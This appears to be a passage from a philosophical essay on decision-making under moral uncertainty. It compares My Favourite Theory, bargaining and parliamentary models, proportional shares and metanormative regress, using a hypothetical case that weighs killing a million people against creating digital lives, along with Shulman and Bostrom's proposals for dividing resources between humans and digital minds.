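What she should do under My Favourite Theory also depends on how she counts theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions, and 10% in ethical egoism. Each version of utilitarianism gets only 9%, so under My Favourite Theory this person should follow egoism, even when they are 90% sure that doing so is wrong.

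Gustafsson and Torpman answer that two views are versions of the same theory only if they could never disagree about what one ought to do. Amplified theories agree about every choice, so they count as one theory. But rights theories that give killing different weights can disagree, so they count separately. As with a credence threshold, dividing the 99% equally among 100 of them defeats the protection. Each gets 0.99%, so total utilitarianism, with its 1%, becomes her favourite, and she should choose Seize.

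If she also split total utilitarianism into 20 versions, it would take more than 1,980 equally credible rights theories to produce this result. But a theory with an adjustable weight can have any number of versions. Counting each version as a separate theory tends to favour theories with few adjustable parts, whatever their total probability.

Gustafsson abandoned the rule in 2022 for a different reason. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the rule can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than some alternative on every theory the person has any credence in. Suppose that on Monday the decision-maker has 51% credence in the welfare theory and can kill one person to save two. By Tuesday, new arguments have raised her credence in the rights theory to 51%, and she can create a million happy lives by breaking a minor promise, which is a wrong of one unit on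 the rights theory. Under My Favourite Theory, she should kill on Monday and keep the promise on Tuesday. The opposite choices would have been better by 999,999 units on the welfare theory and by 997 on the rights theory.

Under a related rule, My Favourite Option, she chooses the option most likely to be permissible. Splitting the rights theory into a hundred versions then makes no difference, since all of them forbid Seize. But the result depends on how she divides the options. Suppose three rights theories, with 17% credence each, forbid Seize but require her to compensate the people for the scare in three different ways. The welfare theory has the other 49%. Each way of compensating them is then only 17% likely to be permissible, while Seize is 49% likely to be, so she chooses Seize although she is 51% sure that it is mass murder.

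Newberry and Ord compare the rules using the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a view that counts only human welfare, which favours pork pie. She has 30% in a view that counts pigs but not clams, which favours linguine with clams, and 10% in a view that counts both, which favours lentil curry. The remaining 20% is in a view that bans pork but permits the linguine and the curry. My Favourite Theory recommends the pie, and My Favourite Option recommends the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think that MEC would probably recommend the curry, because the pie and the linguine might be seriously wrong, while the curry is at worst a slightly less enjoyable meal.

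### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a morally uncertain person should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This belief gives even a majority a reason to bargain, because a single vote for an option it dreads would give that option some chance of winning. The option with the most votes actually wins, so an improbable theory never determines the outcome by luck. Real delegates would notice the deception, but Newberry and Ord can stipulate that the imaginary ones do not.

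They expect Kira's parliament to settle on the curry, which no delegate strongly objects to. A theory cannot gain delegates by treating every decision as momentous, so the parliament resists fanaticism. In the seizure case, 99 delegates vote for Respect and one votes for Seize. The two sides want opposite things and have no third option to bargain over, so Respect wins and the million people are safe.

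The parliament can also choose compromises that MEC would never select. Suppose one option is worth 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another is worth 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and a third is worth 0.4 on both. MEC always ranks at least one of the first two options above the third, whatever the credences and the exchange rate. Delegates might well accept the third option as a compromise, but the description of the parliament doesn't determine which of several acceptable bargains they would strike.

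### Nash bargaining and its fallback

Bargaining theory can fill that gap. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat each theory as a player and apply a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. It requires a disagreement point, d, which is the fallback if the players reach no agreement. An option is acceptable only if no theory ranks it below the fallback. Among the acceptable options, the decision-maker chooses the one that maximizes

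(W(a) − W(d))ᵖ × (R(a) − R(d))¹⁻ᵖ

where W(a) and R(a) are the choiceworthiness of option a on the welfare theory and the rights theory, and p is her credence in the welfare theory. Each bracket measures how much better the option is than the fallback on one theory. The product is zero if either theory gains nothing, so it favours options that are reasonably good on both.

Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by a thousand multiplies every product by the same factor, so the choice doesn't change. Scaling up a theory's numbers therefore gives it no extra influence, and the method needs no exchange rate between theories. Splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change the choice either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original credence.

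The theories themselves don't determine the fallback. People who fail to agree on a wage fall back on their other options, but moral theories have none. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possible fallbacks, and in the seizure case the choice between them matters more than the credences do. The table assumes that the decision-maker has 1% credence in the welfare theory and can choose by lottery.

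| Fallback | Result |
|---|---|
| The worst available result on each theory | 1% chance of Seize |
| A lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals its credence | 1% chance of Seize |
| Doing nothing, if that means Respect | Respect |
| Doing nothing, if the seizure is already under way | Seize |

If doing nothing means Respect, the people are safe even if she is 99.9% sure of the welfare theory, because according to the rights theory, any chance of Seize is worse than the fallback. If a seizure is under way and will go ahead unless she stops it, then by the same reasoning, she should let it continue, even if she is 99.9% sure of the rights theory.

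The worst-result fallback has a further weakness. Suppose she could also carry out a crueller seizure, which would kill 200 million people and create one more life than Seize. This lowers the fallback on the rights theory from −10⁹ to −2 × 10¹¹, so killing a million people is now much better than the fallback on that theory. The Nash product is then highest if she chooses Seize for certain, as long as her credence in the welfare theory is above about 0.5%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the fallback without any option that some alternative beats on one theory and at least matches on every other. That would exclude a crueller seizure with no extra benefit, but the one additional life keeps this one in.

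They acknowledge that Nash bargaining can follow a low-credence theory when the fallback is very bad according to the more probable one. They also object to how it treats lotteries. In their example, James wants to divide a charitable budget between poverty and animal welfare because he is unsure how to compare the two. If good done is proportional to money spent, Nash bargaining recommends dividing the budget in proportion to his credences, but it ranks tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to the winner as equally good. Few people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin.

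The 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively concludes that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC. The published version (2024) is more favourable to bargaining, finding it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### Deciding several things at once

Bargaining between theories works best when it covers several decisions at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a million dollars on homeless people or on reducing the risk of extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism, on which the choice about money matters far more, and common-sense morality, on which the choice about killing does. Under Nash bargaining with the worst-result fallback, she should toss a coin for each decision if she takes them separately. If she takes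 them together, she should let the two die and spend the money on extinction risk, so that each decision follows the theory on which it matters more.

The million people could benefit from a similar bargain. Suppose the decision-maker also controls unclaimed resources that could support 10¹⁵ happy digital lives, and that the rights theory counts giving those resources away as a loss of only 10⁶. If she bargains over both decisions together, with the worst-result fallback, she should leave the people alone and give the digital minds all the unclaimed resources, even at 1% credence in the welfare theory. If she bargains over the two decisions separately, there is a 1% chance that she kills the million.

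The result therefore depends on which decisions Jenny groups together. Newberry and Ord note that making decisions separately can leave every theory worse off, while a single decision covering her whole life would be far too complicated to make. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose grouping whatever plans a person can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide both of her questions at once, so she should. This is sensible, but it makes the million people's safety depend partly on whether she happens to be deciding about the unclaimed resources on the same day.

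### Giving each theory a share

Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the common intuition that someone torn between two causes should give to both. In their example, Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 40% in one that reverses the ratio. If the theories share a scale, MEC tells her to spend everything on deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split the money 60 to 40.

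The Moral Marketplace gives each theory an imaginary representative, who owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to her credence in the theory. Without an agreement, each representative spends that share as the theory recommends. They sign a contract only if each prefers it to spending separately. If several contracts meet this condition, they choose the one with the highest Nash product, which multiplies together the representatives' gains from the contract. Each gain has the same exponent, because credence has already determined the shares.

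A contract can avoid obvious waste. Suppose Jane is evenly split between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is seriously wrong. Without a contract, the utilitarian representative would fund fertility treatment and the anti-natalist one would fund contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Bed nets against malaria do some good according to both theories, so the representatives agree to spend the whole fortune on nets.

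Some choices cannot be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider someone with 10% credence that she should push a man, George, in front of a trolley to save two strangers, and 90% that she must not. Each representative holds a lottery ticket with a chance of deciding equal to the credence. If the representatives cannot agree on a contract, she could actually run the lottery, which gives George a 10% chance of being pushed, or she could take the option with the best chance of winning, which spares him. The three philosophers disagree about whether the lottery is acceptable. In the seizure case, the lottery would mean a 1% chance of killing a million people, and the likelier option would be Respect.

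The marketplace divides the decision-maker's resources among the theories' representatives, so we first have to settle which resources are hers. If the million people's resources counted as hers to divide, 1% credence in the welfare theory would give its representative the resources of 10,000 people, all of whom would die. Some other principle has to establish that these resources are not hers before the representatives can bargain.

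Chappell (2026) proposes such a principle in *The train to crazy town*. Chappell accepts that MEC might suit an ideal agent but thinks that people reason too unreliably to rely on it entirely. They should instead divide their resources among imaginary subagents, one for each credible worldview, roughly in proportion to its credibility. No worldview can then swamp the others, and including one that never deserved a place wastes only a small share of the resources. Chappell admits that the method of division is somewhat arbitrary and doubts that the shares could reflect stakes without bringing swamping back.

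To prevent violence and theft, Chappell relies on common-sense constraints rather than on the shares. Chappell thinks people should keep to these constraints because calculations in favour of breaking them are usually mistaken, and the person calculating can't tell which ones are the exceptions. This is a good reason for a real decision-maker to distrust the figure of 10¹² in the seizure case, but because it concerns her reliability, it would weaken if her forecasts became very good. Chappell's constraints are practical safeguards and don't depend on the million people having a right to what they live on.

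### Three ways to divide everything

Shulman and Bostrom consider a larger division, of all the resources that humans and digital minds might eventually have. They compare three policies.

| Policy | Share for humans | Share for super-beneficiaries | Score on the welfare theory | Score on the human-interest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.9999 | 0.9 |

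The human-interest view judges a policy only by how well humans do under it, so it contains no constraints and is not a rights theory. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that C would be about 99.99% as good as B from a total utilitarian perspective and at least 90% as desirable as A from an ordinary human one. They favour making C more likely at the expense of both A and B, partly as a hedge against moral error.

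The 90% figure depends on enormous growth. Today, 0.01% of the resources humans live on would support about 800,000 of the world's eight billion people. Total resources would have to be about 10,000 times larger for everyone to keep their present standard of living. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to make that much wealth possible, but until they do, C would be a catastrophe for humans.

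MEC does not always choose C. Let R be the size of the welfare theory's full range, from A to B, relative to the full range of the human-interest view. At 1% credence in the welfare theory and 99% in the human-interest view, the expected scores are

A: 0.99
B: 0.01R
C: 0.009999R + 0.891

C is the best policy if R is between about 10 and 891,000. A is better if R is lower. If R is higher, B is better because the last 0.01% of resources is worth more to the super-beneficiaries than survival is to humans, even after multiplying by the credences.

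R could reach 891,000. If the human-interest view's full range is worth eight billion lives, B wins once the welfare theory's range is worth more than about 7.1 × 10¹⁵ lives. Greaves and Ord estimate 70 trillion future human lives. Replacing each with 120 digital lifetimes would give 8.4 × 10¹⁵ lives, without using any resources from space.

It would take larger stakes to override a smaller reserve. If a billionth of all resources were enough for a score of 0.5 on the human-interest view, MEC would favor leaving humans that much over leaving them nothing until R reached about 50 billion. Because providing for humans takes only a small share of resources in a very rich world, MEC protects them at higher stakes than one might expect, though still only up to a limit.

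If the decision-maker rescales the theories to have equal variance over the three policies, the size of R no longer matters. She should then choose C when her credence in the welfare theory is between about 9.5% and 99.99%, and A when it is below that range.

If she must choose one of the three policies outright, and the fallback is the worst result on each theory, Nash bargaining picks C at every credence between 0 and 1. A and B each leave one theory with no gain over the fallback, so the product of the two theories' gains is zero. If she can choose by lottery, Nash bargaining picks C with certainty only when her credence in the welfare theory is between 10% and 99.99%. At 1%, the best bargain is a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C.

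With the marketplace's fallback, the human-interest view's representative would reject C. If the resources were the decision-maker's to divide, 99% credence in that view would entitle its representative to 99% of them, compared with the 0.01% that C offers. Even with 1% credence, the representative would start with a hundred times what C offers.

| Rule | Humans' share at 1% credence in the welfare theory | At 60% | At 99% |
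|---|---|---|---|
| MEC, R = 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | None |
| MEC, R = 1,000,000 | None | None | None |
| My Favourite Theory | All | None | None |
| Equal variance | All | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Nash, worst-result fallback, no lotteries | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Proportional shares | 99% | 40% | 1% |

### How a share differs from a constraint

The last two rows differ by a factor of up to 9,900 only because the fallbacks differ. A constraint against killing does not vary with the fallback, since it forbids the same act whatever would have happened if negotiations had failed. Shulman and Bostrom raise a related worry about bargaining between humans and digital minds, which is that if each party's share reflects its power, the method comes close to "might makes right" and offers nothing to the vulnerable. Bargaining between theories avoids this problem when the theories are weighted by credence,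 but power still affects the outcome if the fallback is whatever would actually happen without an agreement, as when a seizure is already under way.

A representative can also trade its share away. Suppose 5,000 of the million people live on especially rich land that could support ten million digital lives per resident. The decision-maker could take only that land, killing the 5,000 and creating 50 billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in the welfare theory, so in the lottery version of the marketplace, that theory's representative has a 1% chance of imposing Seize.

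| | Welfare theory | Rights theory |
|---|---|---|
| No contract (1% chance of Seize) | 10¹⁰ | −10⁷ |
| Take the land of the 5,000 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | −5 × 10⁶ |

Both representatives prefer the second row, and it has the highest Nash product of any available contract, so the decision-maker should kill the 5,000, even though she is 99% sure that this is mass murder. If the representatives had failed to agree, she could have taken the option more likely to be right and killed nobody. With Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's credence-weighted product and the same fallback, the result would be a lottery with about a 22% chance of killing the 5,000.

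A defender of constraints would say that the rights representative should never have accepted the bargain, since a rule against killing to prevent more killings may also forbid agreeing to deaths that are certain to avoid a small chance of more. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume in their model that every theory ranks gambles by expected value, and a representative who reasoned this way would not be doing so.

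Shares also belong to theories or to humanity as a whole, whereas constraints protect each person. Policy C reserves 0.01% of all resources for humans without settling which humans receive it. The million people could lose everything and die while the rest of humanity lived very well on the reserve. On the human-interest view, this would be a small loss.

### What constraints leave unprotected

A constraint protects only what people already have. Shulman and Bostrom stress that the arrival of super-beneficiaries could badly harm human interests even if nobody violated a right, because digital minds might have stronger claims to state aid, natural resources and other scarce goods.

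Their main example is a universal basic income, which many people propose as an answer to unemployment caused by AI. Suppose a government has just enough money to keep eight billion people alive, and 800 billion digital minds with equal moral status then qualify for the same payment. An equal stipend would cover about 1% of what a human needs to survive, but it would be enough for a digital mind that could live on 1/120 of a human's budget. Paying according to how much each recipient benefits would be even worse for humans, since the same money might buy a year of life for a digital mind or a day for a human.

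The government in this example fails to aid people who need help but takes nothing that belongs to anyone, and most rights theories treat that as much less serious than killing. Someone already living on the stipend could object that cutting it takes away what she has and needs, as in the case of the failing power grid. That objection is weaker for people who have only just lost their jobs. They may not be able to live on wages, because Shulman and Bostrom expect that copying digital minds could push pay down towards the cost of running one.

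Taxation raises a similar problem. Many people who believe in property rights also accept taxes that fund aid to the needy. If digital minds are the neediest and gain most from each dollar, a tax system that treats everyone alike could transfer much of humans' wealth to them without anything that looks like a seizure. Nobody yet owns most of the energy and material in space, so humans would have a claim to some of it if a share were reserved for them, but not from a constraint against taking people's possessions.

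Under ordinary democratic principles, a digital supermajority would control both transfer payments and property law, so voting could affect even what people already own. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules we would accept for humans who could copy themselves at will. We would probably limit copying, require parents to show that they could support their offspring, or make people share one vote with their copies. If such rules would be fair to humans, similar ones may be fair to digital minds.

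The rules would also have to last. Shulman and Bostrom consider this harder than describing a good compromise, because humans would be relying on minds that are much faster and more numerous to honour it. They suggest, for example, that most of the digital minds created should be ones that want to uphold the arrangement. They also ask whether it is wrong to design someone's preferences so that she will consent, since many people would object to engineering human children in the same way.

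## Whether doubt about the repairs brings swamping back

Each of these repairs can be disputed, so a decision-maker who is nearly sure of a rule that protects the million people may still give some credence to maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). If she weighs the two rules by how probable each is and how much is at stake according to each, she is applying MEC to the choice between rules, and swamping can return.

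### Weighing decision rules by their stakes

Suppose she is 99% sure that she should ignore any moral theory with a credence below 2%, and gives the other 1% to plain MEC. She still has 1% credence in the welfare theory. The first rule counts only the case against Seize, which is 0.99 × 10⁹ = 9.9 × 10⁸. MEC also counts the expected gain, 0.01V. If she weighs the two rules by credence, Seize scores

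0.01 × 0.01V − 9.9 × 10⁸

Seize therefore wins once V exceeds 9.9 × 10¹², or 9.9 million lives per victim, compared with 99,000 under plain MEC. Her confidence in the repair makes the required gain 100 times larger, but a gain above that threshold still overrides the victims' protection. The earlier advantage of 120 to 1 would exceed it if the advantage lasted a million years and each digital life were ten times as good as a human one, because it would then produce about 15 million lives' worth of welfare per victim.

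Baker raises the same problem for the bounded utility function, using the earlier example of a person with 0.001% credence in a fanatical theory that assigns a value of a million to the second of two acts. MEC recommends the second act, and the bounded rule recommends the first. Baker then treats the two rules as rivals and scores each act by how strong the reason is to choose it according to each rule.

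| | MEC | Bounded expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| First act | 10 | 9.97 |
| Second act | 15 | 5 |
| Second act, if the fanatical theory gives it infinite value | ∞ | 5 |

Baker doesn't combine these scores, because there is no accepted theory of how to do so. If the person weights them by credence and is 99% sure of the bounded rule, the first act wins by 9.97 to 5.1. But if the fanatical theory values the second act at 50 million, MEC's score for it rises to 505 while the bounded rule's stays at about 5, and the second act wins by 10.00 to 9.97. If the value is infinite, any credence in MEC above zero is enough for the second act to win. Baker notes that anyone who accepted fanaticism would have to prioritize investigating theories with infinite stakes, which would lead them from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism.

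A person who is certain that utility has a ceiling can still be unsure how high it is, and some credence in a very high ceiling has much the same effect as credence in MEC. Baker observes that someone who simply follows the bounded rule tacitly ignores both possibilities. Ignoring them may be correct, but it needs an argument.

Letting stakes decide between rules has a precedent in an argument by MacAskill and four co-authors, which Baker cites. It concerns causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, and evidential decision theory, which also counts what the act is evidence for. In some cases where the two conflict, much more seems to be at stake on the evidential theory. MacAskill and his co-authors argue that a person should then follow it even if she finds the causal theory much more probable.

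### The argument that fanaticism dominates

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that people who are unsure about fanaticism should mostly act like fanatics. Suppose someone has 50% credence that value has an upper limit, and compares three deals:

- Deal A pays 50,000 units of value if value is bounded.
- Deal B pays 10 billion units if value is unbounded.
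- Deal C gives a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of infinite value if value is unbounded.

B seems better than A, because it offers far more value with the same probability. B and C both yield value only if value is unbounded, and in that case someone who maximizes expected value will prefer any chance of infinite value to a finite amount. So C is better than B and, by transitivity, better than A. The post extends the argument to rules that ignore tiny probabilities by adding deals that yield value only if such a rule is correct.

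The crucial step is the claim that B is better than A. It assumes that amounts of value are comparable across views and that the person should weigh them by expectation. This is plausible when the credences are equal and the amounts differ so much. According to the post, the same logic works for someone with a one-in-ten-billion credence in fanaticism, but the conclusion then depends much more on this assumption. In the extended version, the fanatical view's finite deal yields 500 billion units. At that credence it is worth only 50 units in expectation, so it no longer clearly beats 50,000 units on a view she finds likely. A larger amount would restore the comparison for someone who maximizes expected value, but someone who ignores one-in-ten-billion credences would have no reason to accept it.

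Bentham's Bulldog says that resisting the argument means either giving up transitivity or preferring A to B. A third possibility is that neither deal is better, because the two views share no scale. Michael O'Connor objects along these lines in a comment, saying that the argument treats value as a common currency that one can count like apples. The reply is that the argument needs only particular comparisons, in which something on one view is clearly better than something on the other. This requires less than a complete scale, but a sceptic like O'Connor would reject these comparisons too.

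The post also expresses doubt that a similar argument could settle disputes between deontology and consequentialism, because the two views value different kinds of things. That doubt is little help to the decision-maker in the seizure case if she has already put killings and new lives on one scale, as MEC and most of the repairs require.

### Refusing to weigh the rules

She could deny that decision rules have comparable stakes. Multiplying every utility in Baker's example by 1,000 changes none of the bounded rule's recommendations, but it makes the rule's preference for the first act count 1,000 times as much against MEC. At 1% credence in MEC, the fanatical theory would then have to value the second act at about 49 billion, instead of 50 million, for that act to win. The argument from stakes fails if no scaling is correct, but under any correct scaling, a large enough value for the second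 act still outweighs the bounded rule's preference.

The objection is weaker for the rule that ignores theories below 2%. That rule applies MEC to the remaining theories, so it and MEC measure Seize in the same unit, lives saved. A sceptic can still deny that a unit gives her equally strong reason to act on both rules, but she needs an argument for treating them so differently.

Another reply is to accept that the stakes are comparable but refuse to combine them by taking an expectation. Someone who gave up MEC because of swamping has the same reason not to use it to choose between rules. She could follow the most probable decision rule instead. With 99% credence in one repair, she would then leave the people alone however large the gain.

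However, following the most probable rule has the same weakness as following the most probable moral theory. Suppose she divides her 99% credence in bounded utility equally among 100 possible ceilings. Each version then has 0.99%, so plain MEC, with 1%, becomes her most probable rule, and she should choose Seize. She also has to be sure that following the most probable rule is the right way to settle the matter.

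### Following the true theory regardless of belief

Baker suggests that her doubts about decision rules may be irrelevant. Perhaps the same decision theory governs both factual and moral uncertainty, the true theory is not fanatical, and people ought to follow it whatever they believe about it. Baker calls the last claim hard externalism about decision theory and leaves its defence to future research.

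Under hard externalism, if the true rule protects the million people, they keep that protection even when the decision-maker is 99% sure of MEC. If MEC is true, she ought to choose Seize even when she is 99% sure of a repair. So hard externalism prevents swamping one level up, but whether it prevents the original swamping depends on which rule is true.

Externalists such as Weatherson, Harman and Hedden apply the same idea to morality, holding that a person's moral doubts make no difference to what she ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman argues that if such doubts made a difference, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, which she denies.

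Under externalism, what the decision-maker must do in the seizure case depends on which theory is true. If the rights theory is true, she must leave the people alone however much the digital minds would gain, even if she is 99.9% sure that the theory is false. If the welfare theory is true, she must kill the million for a net gain of a single life, even if she is 99% sure that this is mass murder. So if the rights theory is true, its defenders can dismiss the 1% credence in the welfare theory altogether. But externalism doesn't help the decision-maker find out whether the rights theory is true.

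In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney uses a case from the philosopher Abelard Podgorski against this view. Someone has equal credence in two moral theories and can choose a safe option worth zero or a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. The outcomes are worth 1 and −2 on the first theory, and −2 and 1 on the second. The gamble therefore has an expected value of −0.5 on either theory, so externalism recommends the safe option whichever theory is true.

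Suppose she knows that the first outcome will occur if and only if the first theory is true. This could happen if somebody who knew the true theory had arranged the outcome. The gamble is then certain to be worth 1, yet externalism still recommends the safe option. Tarsney considers this objection nearly decisive, though he notes that not everyone accepts it. The objection doesn't affect Baker's narrower suggestion, because MEC accounts for the link between the theories and the outcomes and so recommends the gamble.

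### Doubt at every level

If a person needs a rule for choosing between moral theories because she is unsure which is true, she seems to need a second rule for choosing between such rules, and so on without end. Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the project of finding rules for moral uncertainty.

Tarsney imagines an agent with unlimited reasoning power, so that the effort of thinking can't be what stops the regress. Suppose a rule can guide her only if she has no doubts about it or accepts a higher rule that tells her how to act despite her doubts. Since she should have at least a little credence in some conflicting rule at every level, she would then never be rationally permitted to do anything. Tarsney finds this unacceptable and concludes that at least one rule must apply to people whatever they believe about it. He adds that any general account of rationality must apply to people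 who disbelieve it, unless nobody can ever be wrong about what is rational.

Philip Trammell proved that under some conditions the rules come to agree as one goes up the levels. The person must have credence in only finitely many rules at each level, and each rule must score every option on a shared numerical scale. Each rule's score for an option must also fall strictly between the lowest and highest scores that option gets at the level below, unless those are equal.

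For example, suppose the gain from Seize is 1.7 × 10¹¹. At every level, the decision-maker divides her credence equally between an expectational rule, which takes the expected score, and a cautious rule, which takes the midpoint between the expected score and the worst one. At the first level, Seize scores 710 million on the expectational rule and −145 million on the cautious one, so only the expectational rule favours it. At the next level, the scores are about 283 million and 69 million, so both rules favour Seize. Further up, both scores approach 140 million. Convergence therefore settles the choice in favour of killing the million people.

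Tarsney doubts that Trammell's conditions usually hold. My Favourite Theory doesn't compromise, and My Favourite Option doesn't seem to give numerical scores. An ideal reasoner should probably also give some credence to infinitely many rules, with no limit on their scores. Even when the conditions hold, agreement may require going beyond every finite level.

An uncompromising rule can also prevail with very little credence. In the original seizure case, suppose the decision-maker gives 99% credence at every level to taking expectations and 1% to scoring each option by its worst possible score. Each extra level moves the expected score of Seize 1% closer to −10⁹. After about 230 levels it falls below zero, and both rules favour Respect. The same would happen for any finite gain, though a larger gain would take more levels. But if she also gave 1% to scoring each option by its best possible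 score, the two extreme rules would never agree.

Sepielli answers, in *Should You Look Before You Leap* (The Philosophers' Magazine), by distinguishing doubts a person would admit to if asked to bet her life from doubts that leave her feeling directionless. Only the second kind stops her from acting, and it usually runs out after a level or two. Sepielli grants that this explains how people manage to act but doesn't show that they act well. A doctor who is unsure whether a child can take a medicine is no less reckless if a large swig of coffee gives her the confidence to prescribe it.

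The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine therefore concludes that higher-level rules postpone moral recklessness but do not eliminate it. Acting on an unexamined rule for combining decision rules is better than acting on an unexamined decision rule, because it gives some weight to every rule the person finds plausible. This is sensible advice, but in the seizure case, giving weight to every plausible rule also restores MEC's influence.

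Tarsney ends the regress at the rule for handling moral uncertainty. He holds that practical rationality consists in responding appropriately to one's beliefs about the reasons for and against each option. Moral doubts should therefore affect the choice, because they are doubts about those reasons, while doubts about which decision rule is rational have no direct effect. This gives Baker's suggestion the justification it lacked for treating the two kinds of doubt differently, and it prevents swamping from returning through doubts about decision rules.

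Which rule applies to everyone is still an open question. Tarsney uses MEC as his example, and if that is the rule, the decision-maker should choose Seize however confident she is in a repair. He says a rule that ignored very small probabilities would serve his argument just as well, but such a rule would protect the million people only if it ignored a probability of 1%. He prefers a rule that forbids only stochastically dominated options, which in the simple seizure case permits her to leave the people alone. But he believes this rule agrees surprisingly closely with MEC in normal conditions of uncertainty, so a real decision-maker might not have that permission.
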